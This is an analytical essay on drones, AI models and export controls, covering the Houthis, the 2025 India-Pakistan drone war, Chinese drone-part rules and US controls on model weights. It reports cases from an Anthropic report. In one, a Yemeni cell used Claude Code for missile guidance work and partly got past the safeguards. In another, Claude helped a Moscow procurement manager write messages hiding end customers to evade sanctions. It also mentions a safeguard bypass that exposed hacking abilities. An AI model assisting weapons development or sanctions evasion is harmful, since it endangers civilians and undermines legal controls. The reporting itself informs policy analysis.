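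The Houthis have chosen their targets with some care. In talks in Oman in September, they promised to keep sparing American ships but reserved the right to attack Saudi ones. gCaptain's *Red Sea Crisis* reported that two of the largest container lines, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, were bringing three more services back through the Red Sea in mid-November. The Houthis' selectiveness may help explain why the lines were returning while the Houthis and Saudi Arabia were still at war. On November 30 the Houthis said they had sent Saudi Arabia a seven-point ceasefire proposal through Oman. Saudi Arabia had not replied, and both sides were still attacking each other.

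### A missile team that used a closed model

Anthropic described the Yemeni cell in the same report as the Russian drone-swarm freelancers and the Malian surveillance platform. The cell had three programs: a guided rocket, a multistage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Few states have built such a vehicle, which maneuvers toward its target at more than five times the speed of sound.

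The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. The rest of the computing equipment was cheap and easy to find, consisting of free autopilot software and a flight computer similar to the kind in a phone. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the team's requests.

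The team test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the team asked Claude what had gone wrong. Of the four weapons development cases Anthropic describes, this is the only one with a live field test. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell deployed a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the team had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software.

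Claude is a closed model, so a ban on releasing open-weight models would not have affected the cell's main tool. Monitoring by the company that ran the model eventually ended the cell's access, and closer monitoring could have stopped the work earlier.

The ban probably set the cell back, but it is hard to say by how much. The team kept its toolkit and presumably the code it had already saved, and it could turn to an open-weight model for help. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was far behind the best Claude models at writing guidance software, though open-weight models may catch up within months.

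The team faced obstacles besides software. Anthropic does not say why the rocket failed, and the cause could have been its motor, structure, sensors or code. A single failed test is weak evidence that the project was hopeless. More than a third of the ballistic missiles the Houthis fired at Israel failed without being intercepted, although Iran had spent decades developing the technology behind them.

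Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, presents the cell as one of several signs that a handful of people can now do what once took large numbers of engineers, spies or hackers. The Yemeni case supports the narrower claim that Claude replaced programmers on a team that had other skills. Anthropic says the users in its weapons cases already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. Nobody knows how far the team would have got with a few hired programmers instead, but Claude's help could still be considerable for a group under sanctions that cannot easily recruit them.

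Anthropic does not link the cell to a named organization. The Houthis are the obvious suspects because they control northern Yemen and already have a missile program, but the cell's location does not prove that they paid for the work or knew about it. They also claim to have a missile with a range of 2,150 kilometers, slightly more than the cell's stated minimum. If the cell did work for them, one possible motive was to develop missiles that depended less on Iran, but this is a guess. The published facts are equally consistent with a private team hoping to sell its designs.

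Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually discovered weapons programs like this one by examining captured hardware. Anthropic saw the cell's software work but had only a limited view of the wider program. If one of these rockets is seized or found at a crash site, investigators could compare its flight software with the code from the banned accounts. That might show who was using the rocket and how much of Claude's code it contained.

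## Drones and AI in South Asia's unequal rivalries

Like the Houthis, Pakistan faces a much richer opponent and gets many of its best weapons from a foreign patron, in its case China. But Pakistan has a large regular army and nuclear weapons, and it is the richer side on its other disputed border, with Afghanistan.

India spent $92.1 billion on its military in 2025, 7.7 times Pakistan's $11.9 billion, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending. By comparison, Russia spent 2.3 times as much as Ukraine, not counting foreign aid to Ukraine. India's spending rose by roughly $7.5 billion from 2024, an increase equal to nearly two-thirds of Pakistan's budget. But the gap between the two budgets overstates what India can use against Pakistan, because India also has to prepare for a war with China, which spends about 3.6 times as much as India.

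Pakistan cannot afford to match India's stock of fighters and long-range missiles. Drones could let it reach Indian bases cheaply without risking pilots, and make India use up or reveal its air defenses. AI might help either side more quickly combine reports from many radars and cameras, which matters in a war that lasts only days.

### Four days in May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India attacked. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) describes what followed as the first formal drone exchange between the two countries.

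The two governments contradict each other on most of what happened. The table compares their claims with two outside reconstructions. The political scientist Christopher Clary wrote the first, the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), within weeks of the ceasefire. Ladwig's later reconstruction, in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (2026), takes its drone estimates from Adrien Fontanellaz, a military historian at a Swiss research center. India's count for the second night comes from Outlook Business' *Operation Sindoor 2.0*.

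| Time | India's account | Pakistan's account | Outside reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 7 | Hit nine militant sites; won't discuss aircraft losses | Shot down five to seven Indian aircraft | India probably lost two to four aircraft |
| Night of May 7–8 | Pakistan attacked 15 places with drones and missiles | No such attack | Over 300 Pakistani drones |
| Morning of May 8 | Knocked out an air-defense radar in Lahore | Four soldiers hurt, equipment partly damaged | Debris confirms an Indian drone attack |
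| Night of May 8–9 | About 400 drones at 36 places; India destroyed one radar | No such attack; shot down 48 Indian drones | About 600 Pakistani drones |
| Night of May 9–10 | Limited damage at four sites | Major damage at 15 Indian air bases | Clear damage at most of the Pakistani bases India named, almost none visible in India |

Drones played a small part on the first night. India's army used artillery and drones against seven targets near the border. The drones were reportedly SkyStrikers (Layton, 2025, *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*), loitering munitions that circle an area until they find a target. Indian aircraft struck two deeper targets with missiles and glide bombs. Pakistani fighters and air defenses then brought down several Indian aircraft, Pakistan's best result of the conflict. Pakistan first claimed five and later seven (Dawn, 2026, *Drone warfare escalates Pakistan-India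 conflict*).

Over the next three nights Pakistan sent more than 1,000 drones, according to a Swiss estimate reported in Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*. Most seem to have been crude and unarmed, with better ones hidden among them. India identified one type as the Songar, a small armed drone from Turkey. On the last night Pakistan used a larger Turkish one-way attack drone, the Yiha-III. According to India TV (2026), Fontanellaz also lists two large Turkish drones that fire missiles and return, the Bayraktar TB2 and the Akinci.

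India says it engaged only about 600 drones in the whole conflict. Some may have turned back, crashed or gone unnoticed, but the Swiss figure could also be too high. India's army said it had "effectively repulsed" the second night's attack by about 400 drones, but it credited its guns with about 50 and jamming and similar measures with about 20, which is less than a fifth of the total.

Most of the evidence, including satellite images, supports India's claim that Pakistan's raids did little damage, according to the Stimson Center. The Yiha-III's warhead is probably at most a tenth the size of a cruise missile's, so it could have hit things without leaving marks visible from space. But if Pakistan did more damage than India admitted, the damage was small enough for India to hide easily.

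The cost of India's defense is unclear. Layton reports that India used 750 short-range anti-aircraft missiles and some 1,000 guns. Since the second figure counts guns, not shells, both figures probably describe what India deployed and can't be used to calculate a cost per kill. India reportedly met many of the small drones with modernized old guns and jamming, so it did not have to fire an expensive missile at each one, whereas the Gulf states often fired such missiles at cheap drones in March 2026. India still had trouble assigning its defenses to so many targets at once, according to *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026).

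### Drones as bait for radars

Pakistan seems to have sent waves of cheap drones partly to make India switch on its radars, so that Pakistani listening equipment could map India's defenses for later attacks. A radar finds aircraft by sending out radio pulses, which also reveal its position, so a drone that makes a radar switch on can be useful even if it never reaches its target.

India limited what Pakistan could learn by keeping many radars off. Indian air force and army networks combined optical sensors, brief radar use, intercepted signals and reports from civilians into one picture, and gun crews could fire at small drones without a large radar revealing its position. This depended on years of investment in command networks, which a poorer force would find harder to copy than the drones. Low-flying drones still got through gaps in coverage along the Kashmir border.

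India used the same method with better weapons. It reportedly sent Banshee target drones as decoys, together with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, which can home in on a radar's signal. This made the next Indian attack easier, because Pakistani crews had to either leave a radar on, where a Harpy could find it, or switch it off and lose sight of what else was coming.

In that attack, early on May 10, Indian aircraft stayed in their own airspace and fired cruise missiles and other long-range weapons at air bases, radars and command posts. India says it hit at least 11 sites, including a drone base at Murid. The Week (2026) reports the Indian Air Force's assessment that about 50 long-range munitions destroyed targets including four or five F-16s, a radar plane, a transport plane and several large drones on the ground. The Stimson Center had earlier found damaged hangars but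 no clear evidence that India hit any aircraft.

The BrahMos, the missile India relied on most, costs about $5 million. At that price, India's 50 munitions would have cost $250 million, or 2 percent of Pakistan's annual military spending. At the price of Shaheds, Pakistan's 1,000 drones would have cost $20–50 million, and the crude ones were probably much cheaper. Pakistan therefore spent less on its raids, but India's expensive missiles did nearly all the visible damage to bases. India's drones were most useful for clearing the way for those missiles.

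Some of the evidence for India's success comes from people close to its air force. Fontanellaz has since contributed to *Operation Sindoor Revisited* (Naik and Fontanellaz, 2026), published jointly with an Indian air-power institute, and his part warmly praises the Indian Air Force. His study, as reported by The Wire, found that Indian missiles had put Sargodha air base out of action. Yet satellite images showed repairs there by May 11, and the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis judged that the damage would not disable the bases. Commercial images show damage at most of the bases India named, so the broad result doesn't depend on Fontanellaz.

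### Pakistan's Chinese weapons

Pakistan's success on May 7 owed little to commercial technology. A US official told Reuters that Chinese-made J-10 fighters were involved in shooting down Indian aircraft, and debris confirms that Pakistan fired PL-15s, Chinese air-to-air missiles with a range of around 200 kilometers. One theory is that a Swedish-built Erieye radar plane tracked the targets and guided the missiles over a data link. The fighters could then have kept their own radars off, giving Indian pilots very little warning.

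India's air force denies that any PL-15 hit its target. A retired Indian general thinks a Chinese HQ-9 ground-based missile system was the more likely cause of any losses. Friendly fire is also possible, but most explanations attribute any losses to advanced Chinese weapons, which few armed groups could obtain. *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), an article much more favorable to Pakistan, also attributes Pakistan's performance to an integrated defense system of Chinese origin.

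How much China helped Pakistan during the fighting is disputed. An Indian general said Pakistan was getting "live inputs" from China, and Lalwani and colleagues write that Pakistan relied on Chinese satellites and targeting information. Pakistan denies this. Ladwig notes that no independent source has confirmed it, but he considers some such help plausible because Pakistan's network contains so much Chinese equipment.

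Even the drones were mostly weak evidence for the equalizer claim. The types investigators have named are military products from Turkish, Israeli and British manufacturers. Some of the crude drones may have been commercial, but they served as bait. Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, writes that Pakistan had to rely mainly on Chinese and Turkish weapons. Pakistan narrowed the gap for one night by buying advanced weapons from a friendly power, which is how weaker states tried to keep up long before cheap drones.

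### What both sides bought next

Cheap drones have not yet allowed India or Pakistan to spend less on expensive weapons. The conflict pushed up both countries' defense budgets. India raised its planned spending on military aircraft by half and its air force's running costs by 18 percent, while Pakistan placed new orders with China for aircraft and missiles. India has budgeted 7.85 trillion rupees for defense in 2026–27, according to NDTV's *India Now World's 5th Top Military Spender*.

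India has also tried to fix weaknesses that the fighting exposed. It is testing small munitions, jammers and directed-energy weapons against drones, and it plans a national air-defense system called Sudarshan Chakra by 2035. It has sped up a $3.2 billion program for 52 military satellites, partly because it lost track of Pakistani aircraft during the war. It is also developing cheaper guided rockets to supplement the BrahMos missile. The army has new formations, including Rudra brigades, Shaktibaan battalions and Divyastra batteries. In a later monograph, Narang urges these formations to learn from Myanmar's drone war.

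Many Indian drones used open radio frequencies that Pakistan could jam. India also worries that Chinese parts might contain hidden weaknesses, and in 2023 it barred makers of its military drones from using those parts. The ban probably makes Indian drones more expensive, since China dominates the market for components. Some Indian officials have the same security concern about Chinese microelectronics in future S-400s, the Russian air-defense systems that India credits with protecting its airspace in 2025.

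The best-documented software on either side is Akashteer, the Indian army's automated system for combining sensor reports and directing air defenses. Lalwani and colleagues describe plans to add AI that would combine data faster, after slow manual methods delayed decisions in the war. Neither they nor Ladwig nor the Stimson Center mentions either side using an open-weight model. Their studies are about the air war, so the omission is weak evidence about what intelligence offices run on their own computers. If India wanted such a model, its distrust of Chinese parts could well extend to the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. Pakistan, which already trusts China with its air defenses, would have less reason to avoid them.

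### Pakistan's western border

Pakistan has a modern air force, and Afghanistan's Taliban government has almost none. Pakistan accuses that government of sheltering the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement that attacks Pakistani soldiers and police. The Afghan government denies the accusation.

Drones have given Afghanistan some ability to strike back from the air. On July 1, 2026, the Taliban's defense ministry said it had carried out air attacks on Islamic State and other targets in two Pakistani provinces, and Pakistan said it had shot the drones down, RFE/RL reported. Pakistan counted four drones over Balochistan, according to *Afghanistan launches drone strikes inside Pakistan* by the Russian state outlet RT. The attack came days after Pakistani strikes killed 28 people in Afghanistan.

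In September Pakistani officials said they had stopped eight "rudimentary" Afghan drones before they reached the city of Kohat and the border town of Torkham. This time Kabul denied sending any. The next morning Pakistan bombed ten sites in Afghanistan, killing four civilians, according to the Taliban government (Associated Press, *Pakistani airstrikes target Afghanistan after Islamabad accuses Kabul of drone attacks*, 2026). Stephen reports in *Pakistan strikes 10 sites in Afghanistan after drone attacks* that Pakistan used both drones and aircraft in the strikes.

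If the July claim is true, the Taliban government has gained the ability to attack inside Pakistan without an air force. However, neither episode produced confirmed damage, and Pakistan can respond to a few crude drones with jets that Afghanistan cannot stop.

Militants inside Pakistan have also used cheap drones. In 2025 police in the northwestern district of Bannu reported that militants were dropping explosives from commercial quadcopters, as Myanmar's militias had begun doing four years earlier. Such drones help a small group hit a guarded post from outside rifle range, but militants still do far more harm by older means. In September 2026 a suicide bomber and eight gunmen attacked a police compound in Kohat, and the gun battle alone killed at least 21 people. That fits the Gilli brothers' argument that drones offer terrorists poor value compared with bombs, at least where attackers are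 willing to die.

### A lower rung or an easier start

India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170, according to NDTV (2026). The standard account of how such arsenals affect smaller conflicts is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Robert Jervis developed during the Cold War. If each side can destroy the other, neither wants an all-out war. Each knows this about the other, so a limited attack seems less likely to escalate into one. Nuclear stability can therefore lead to more violence at lower levels.

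S. Paul Kapur's *Dangerous Deterrent* (2009) gives a different explanation for South Asia. Kapur argues that Pakistan takes risks because a war might become nuclear, a danger that holds back India's stronger army and brings in foreign mediators. The two explanations differ on whether fear of escalation restrains Pakistan or helps it, and therefore on whether a weapon that seems safer to use would calm the rivalry.

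One hope is that drones give governments a less escalatory option than air strikes by crewed aircraft. A drone has no pilot for the enemy to kill or capture. In 2019 Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and India threatened missile strikes to get him back. Most drones also carry small warheads, and a government can deny having sent them, which gives both sides a chance to avoid further strikes.

This seemed to work for two days in May 2025. No crewed aircraft is known to have crossed the border, and India described its first drone attack as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Probably fewer than 200 people died in total, and artillery and gunfire in Kashmir plausibly killed most of them.

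Yet Pakistan's denials made the exchange harder to control. Because Pakistan said it had sent no drones, its public saw India's reply on May 8 as a fresh attack. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account might have thought that sending drones over Lahore and Karachi, their largest cities, was out of proportion to raids on smaller Indian towns. A year later, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn still described India's drones as a dangerous escalation. India said it bombed the air bases on May 10 because of Pakistan's "relentless" drone attacks. The drone exchange delayed the missile strikes by two nights at most, and India used those nights to weaken the radars that protected the bases.

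The opposing worry is that drones make a crisis easier to start. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), India's chief of defense staff, General Anil Chauhan, said in August 2025 that governments had become more willing to use force because short conflicts can now achieve political aims and precise strikes cost less. Lalwani and colleagues find that Indian commanders now favor "non-contact warfare", the use of missiles, drones and cyberattacks without sending troops across the border. The researchers doubt that this hurts Pakistan enough to change its behavior. If it doesn't, India may feel it has to do the same again after the next terrorist attack.

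The May 2025 crisis only partly supports this worry, because drones probably did more to prolong it than to start it. India would very likely have struck without them. It had also retaliated after attacks in 2016 and 2019, and on the first night in 2025 it risked crewed aircraft and lost some. Drones seem to have mattered more to Pakistan's decision to continue. After shooting down Indian jets, Pakistan could have stopped and declared victory, but it sent hundreds of drones, which risked no pilots and which it could deny.

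The events of September 2026 on the Afghan border support the same conclusion. Pakistan cited eight crude drones, all of which it said it had stopped, as grounds for bombing ten sites. But it had already bombed Afghanistan three days earlier, after attacks by men with guns and explosives.

The most serious nuclear danger in May 2025 came from missiles, but drones added to it. Rumors spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the hills near Sargodha. India denied it, and the Stimson Center found minimal evidence at the time. Ladwig reports that satellite images later confirmed strikes on the entrances to an underground complex near Sargodha air base. The complex reputedly holds some of Pakistan's warheads, though nothing suggests that India was aiming at them. Pakistan would have needed working radars to judge how large such an attack was and where it was heading, and Indian drones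 had been attacking its radars for the previous two days.

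## Export controls on drones, chips and models

India chooses to keep Chinese parts out of its military drones. Most poorer forces can't afford to, because Chinese parts make drones cheap, so they depend on what Beijing lets its companies sell. An export control requires a company to get a license before it sends certain goods abroad, or forbids the sale. A sanctions list instead bars business with named companies and people. Governments have long controlled exports of drones and chips, and since 2025 the United States has tried to control exports of AI models as well.

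### China's rules for drones and parts

China first controlled drone exports in 2002, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023). Much broader rules took effect on September 1, 2023, requiring companies to get a license to export certain drones, as well as engines, radios, infrared cameras, radars and target-marking lasers above set levels of performance. The rules also barred companies from exporting drones below those levels if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer wanted them for military purposes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

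Taken literally, that clause made it illegal to export even a small camera drone for a soldier's use. But soldiers buy the same Mavic that wedding photographers do, and a shop that sells to a middleman may never learn where the drone ends up. When China revised the rules in 2024, it kept a ban on sales that the seller knows are for military use, according to the state-run Global Times. The revision also added precise motion sensors to the control list and lifted temporary limits on some civilian drones, Fortune (2024) reported.

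In 2026 China directed export controls at the United States and Europe. In June it put ten American entities on its control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In July it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 14 European entities. This was retaliation for European sanctions on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*, and had little to do with keeping drones out of wars. In August China began reviewing every controlled drone export to the United States case by case (Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026)).

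China's newest rules apply to all destinations and took effect on November 18, 2026. The commerce ministry and customs issued them jointly with a department of the Central Military Commission, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The table gives the main thresholds, as reported in Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) and Militarnyi's *China Restricts Exports of Drone Components* (2026).

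| Item | What the rules cover |
|---|---|
| Long-endurance drones | Three hours or more in the air, beyond the operator's sight |
| Medium-endurance drones | 30 minutes to three hours, and able to fly in gusts of 46 km/h; a simpler procedure applies |
| Drones with spray tanks | More than 80 liters |
| Engines | Jets with at least 400 newtons of thrust; other aircraft engines above 16 kilowatts |
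| Radios | One watt or more, or able to control more than ten drones |

The rules also cover specially designed autopilots and powerful electric motors. Exporters must tell customs who will use the goods and for what, and officials can hold a shipment if they doubt the answer. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) adds that resale and undeclared uses carry penalties.

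These thresholds mostly cover large drones. An FPV usually flies for less than half an hour on small motors, so it falls below them. DJI rates its Mavic 3 for winds of up to 43 km/h, which seems to put it just under the limit for gusts. Many of the crop sprayers used as bombers in Myanmar have tanks well under 80 liters. The rules are therefore much more likely to affect the supply of Shaheds than that of the small drones that cause most of the deaths at the front.

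### Ukraine and Russia under the Chinese rules

Ukraine bought 60 percent of DJI's worldwide output of Mavics in 2023, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. An October 2025 study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense think tank, found that Ukrainian manufacturers still relied overwhelmingly on Chinese parts after two years of controls, as summarized in FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine’s Surging Drone Industry* (2025). Some of these products reach Ukraine through intermediaries in Poland and the Czech Republic.

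Russia has had easier access to Chinese drone components than Ukraine. RUSI (2025) reported that China was tightening controls toward Ukraine while sending more components to Russia and cooperating on assembling them there. The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Russia gets nearly 90 percent of its sanctioned critical technology from China, up from 80 percent a year earlier. That figure comes from unpublished data and covers far more than drones, but it is consistent with RUSI's account.

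Ukraine responded by making more parts itself. In March 2026, DroneXL (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Ukraine could now build drones without components imported from China, including circuit boards that it could not make a year earlier. Building some drones this way is much easier than building eight million. According to RBC-Ukraine, the Chinese share of components in some Ukrainian drones had fallen to about 38 percent by June, and a few manufacturers made up to 90 percent of their parts locally. Fulco reports in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that some essential parts are still hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost. Magnets are a likely example, because drone motors need them and China dominates their production.

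In August, Ukraine reportedly won an exemption from the European Union to keep buying Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, welcomed the November rules because they cover the jet engines in Russia's newer Shaheds. He also said they left out anti-jamming antennas, navigation modules and several other Chinese parts found in Russian drones (Rushton, 2026, *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*). Two days before the rules began, Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month. If he was right, Russia already had thousands of engines, so a cut in supply would take time to show.

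It is too early to measure the effect, but the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi argues that the rules could hurt Ukraine more than Russia. China requires a license for the exports but has not banned them, so it can approve sales to Russia while Ukrainian buyers face delays, inspections and higher costs. Nobody outside the ministry can check this forecast without figures on licenses granted. Wreckage may eventually help, since investigators can often tell when a part was made. Finding Chinese jet engines made well after November 2026 would show that China was still licensing them or that engines were getting past its controls.

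Western governments' sanctions also have gaps. In September 2025, Ukraine identified an engine made by the Chinese company Telefly in a Russian drone. Fourteen months later, Telefly was not on any American, European, British or even Ukrainian sanctions list, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine listed a Chinese Telefly jet engine in a Russian drone*.

The United States is loosening its own drone controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased the rules for short-endurance drones, partly because buyers could easily get them elsewhere (BIS 2026). A broader rule followed on August 13, the same day as new tariffs on imported drones, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). Sales to military users in China and Russia still need a license (DLA Piper 2026). An American ban on small-drone exports would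 have little effect because the Chinese company DJI alone has about 80 percent of the world's consumer market, which is also why China's controls matter.

### Why Nvidia chips turn up in Russian drones

Russia's V2U attack drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module. The United States bars almost all chip sales to Russia, and Nvidia ended its business there in 2022. The module still reaches Russia because it is sold as an ordinary product in almost every other country.

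The best-known American chip controls, in force since October 2022, restrict the powerful processors that companies use to train AI models. Their main target is China. The version from October 2023 gives each chip a score:

**score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

A chip not marketed for data centers needs a license only if it scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H100, a data center processor, scores about 15,800. The Jetson AGX Orin, the most powerful of the Orin family, scores about 1,100. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many ordinary gaming graphics cards.

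For Russia, the controls depend on a chip's destination, not its computing power. They work badly for a mass-market part because the manufacturer usually sells to a distributor, which sells to shops, which sell to robot makers, universities and hobbyists. The illegal export may happen several sales later, when Nvidia no longer knows who has the chip.

Quantity also affects how easily governments can detect the use of controlled chips. A company that wants to train a large model needs thousands of data center chips, a building to put them in, enough electricity for a small town, and years of replacement parts and technical support. Governments can look for all of these. A drone needs one module, which can be smaller than a credit card, and cheaper versions cost a few hundred dollars. A few boxes hold enough modules for a thousand drones, and investigators usually see a module only after the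 drone has crashed.

Even with a perfect block on Nvidia Jetson computers, a weaker side would still have the $50 to $100 modules that follow a target the pilot has marked. The block would mainly affect drones that recognize targets for themselves, and losing those would probably hurt Russia more than it would a militia.

Controls on data center chips affect poorer armies less directly. Few of them will train a large model, but they may want to run one, and the best open-weight models need at least eight large processors. The controls also make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train the open-weight models that others download, though these models remain only months behind the best closed ones.

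### Closed weights and published weights

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls to the models themselves. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take 10,000 processors more than nine months if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

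The framework also divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import chips fairly freely, countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. Ukraine, Poland and India were all in the capped group, so Ukraine, though at war with Russia, would have faced tighter limits than Ireland, which was among the eighteen.

The framework did not control published weights, and it exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. Every strong open release would therefore have exempted some closed models, and at today's pace the rule would have covered only closed models released in the past several months.

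The exemption for published weights follows a general principle of American export law, that information anyone can obtain and may freely pass on is mostly outside the regulations. Oddly, this meant that a company would have needed a license to send its weights to one foreign laboratory, but not to post them for the whole world. The principle makes more sense for a physics paper, since there is little use in stopping a traveler from carrying a journal that foreign libraries already have.

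The US government found software hard to control in the 1990s, when it classified strong encryption as a munition. Researchers and programmers spread the methods through papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. That year a federal appeals court also ruled, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is unclear whether it also protects model weights, which people cannot read as they read code.

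The exemption is a regulation, so the Commerce Department could narrow it. It did so in 2020 for 3D-printable gun files, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for model weights would stop law-abiding American companies from publishing new ones, but it wouldn't affect copies already abroad or models that Chinese companies publish from China.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it but kept the underlying legal powers.

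### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used those powers in a new way by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license for a particular export, without any public rule. The letter covered Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and applied to every foreign person anywhere, including those working legally in the United States. Reports suggest that the department acted because a way around the safeguards gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities.

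Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that used them through large cloud services lost access at the same time. On June 26, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on July 1 with tighter safeguards.

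According to legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and transfers of weights, and American law had not generally treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export.

The order worked in that nobody could use the models while Anthropic had them switched off, which no control on open-weight models could achieve. But the order's connection to weapons was weak. Anthropic reports that none of its conventional weapons cases, including the Yemeni missile team and the Russian drone swarm, involved Mythos or Fable. Those users had older or less powerful Claude models, which the June letter did not cover.

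The order showed allied governments that a foreign model they rely on can become unavailable within days and without notice. Their contracts usually offered no remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Europe built Galileo because Washington could deny the GPS signal, despite decades of alliance, while Russia and China built their own systems.

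For all but a few states, building a rival to the best closed models is far harder than launching satellites. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. A cheaper fallback is to run open-weight or licensed models on government computers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A European state can easily afford that, but a very poor state probably cannot.

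### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July, reports that Washington was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models cast doubt on that fallback too. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, urged the government to base safeguards on a model's capabilities and use rather than on its publication. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The leading closed-model companies did not sign the statement as first published. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

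Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with free Chinese ones.

The Little Tech letter distinguished a service run by a Chinese company from a copy of a Chinese model's weights on an American computer. An isolated copy cannot send its users' questions to China, although it may still have flaws or biases from its training.

A ban on copies of the model weights would restrict domestic use but have little effect on foreign armies. It would not stop the models from running in a Chinese military laboratory or on a computer in Sanaa. It could affect countries that use American cloud companies and make American sites stop hosting the files. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to keep their own copies of the weights and the computers to run them. They add that Beijing could also withhold future models, so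 downloading Chinese models protects only against losing access to existing ones.

### A procurement manager in Moscow

AI can also help people get around controls on physical goods. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for civilian and military goods, probably for Russian government and defense customers. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors and solar cells for spacecraft.

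The manager had Claude find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and write messages that hid who the final customers were. Claude also handled much of the routine work, such as collecting prices and merging purchase lists. Briefings to the manager's director openly described the purpose as avoiding European controls. Anthropic banned the account but does not say how many of the orders arrived, and it could not confirm that every customer was part of the Russian state.

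Russia had such networks long before it had chatbots, so the chatbot probably helped by saving clerical time. Anthropic says this kind of work is hard to detect because each request looks mundane. Writing to suppliers is also much easier for an open-weight model than writing flight software. If the manager had run one locally, no AI company would have seen the briefings, and investigators would have had to find them on the bureau's computers.

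### Who bears the cost

Export controls hurt a force most when it buys on the open market and its enemy has a government supplier. Ukraine is in this position when it buys Chinese drone parts. Myanmar's resistance was in the same position, and it paid more for fewer drones while the army bought thousands from China.

Poverty alone does not put a force in that position. The Houthis are under a UN arms embargo, but Iran supplies them. Pakistan is far poorer than India, but China sells it fighters and missiles. In Ukraine, controls on American chips and models even favor the weaker side, because Ukrainian companies can legally buy Jetsons and use Claude, while Russians have to buy smuggled Jetsons and fake their location to use Claude.

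Export controls can help or hinder poorer forces that rely on drones and open-weight AI models, depending largely on who issues the controls. Poor forces without a state backer are the most exposed to them because they have nobody to grant them an exception.

### Delay, cost and evidence

An export control can be worthwhile without stopping every shipment if it makes an enemy wait, pay more or leave evidence of its purchases.

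Ukraine's experience gives a rough measure of the delay export controls can cause. After China introduced broad rules in September 2023, Ukraine took about two and a half years to build drones without parts imported from China, even with a large industry, foreign money and the urgency of war. A militia could take much longer or never manage it.

Higher prices have a limited effect on the drones' cost advantage. If Chinese parts account for half the price of a $400 FPV and a control makes them 50 percent more expensive, the drone costs $500. At the success rates used earlier, disabling an armored vehicle then costs $2,500 to $5,000, up from $2,000 to $4,000. That is still a small fraction of the price of a Javelin missile. But the same budget buys a fifth fewer drones, a noticeable loss for a force already short of them.

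Component shortages can do more harm than high prices. In December 2025, RBC-Ukraine reported an assessment that Western sanctions were only partially effective, but that Russia could not always get the components it needed, or enough of them at an acceptable price. The assessment comes from the Ukrainian side, which wants sanctions to continue, but its claim is more modest than one would expect from propaganda.

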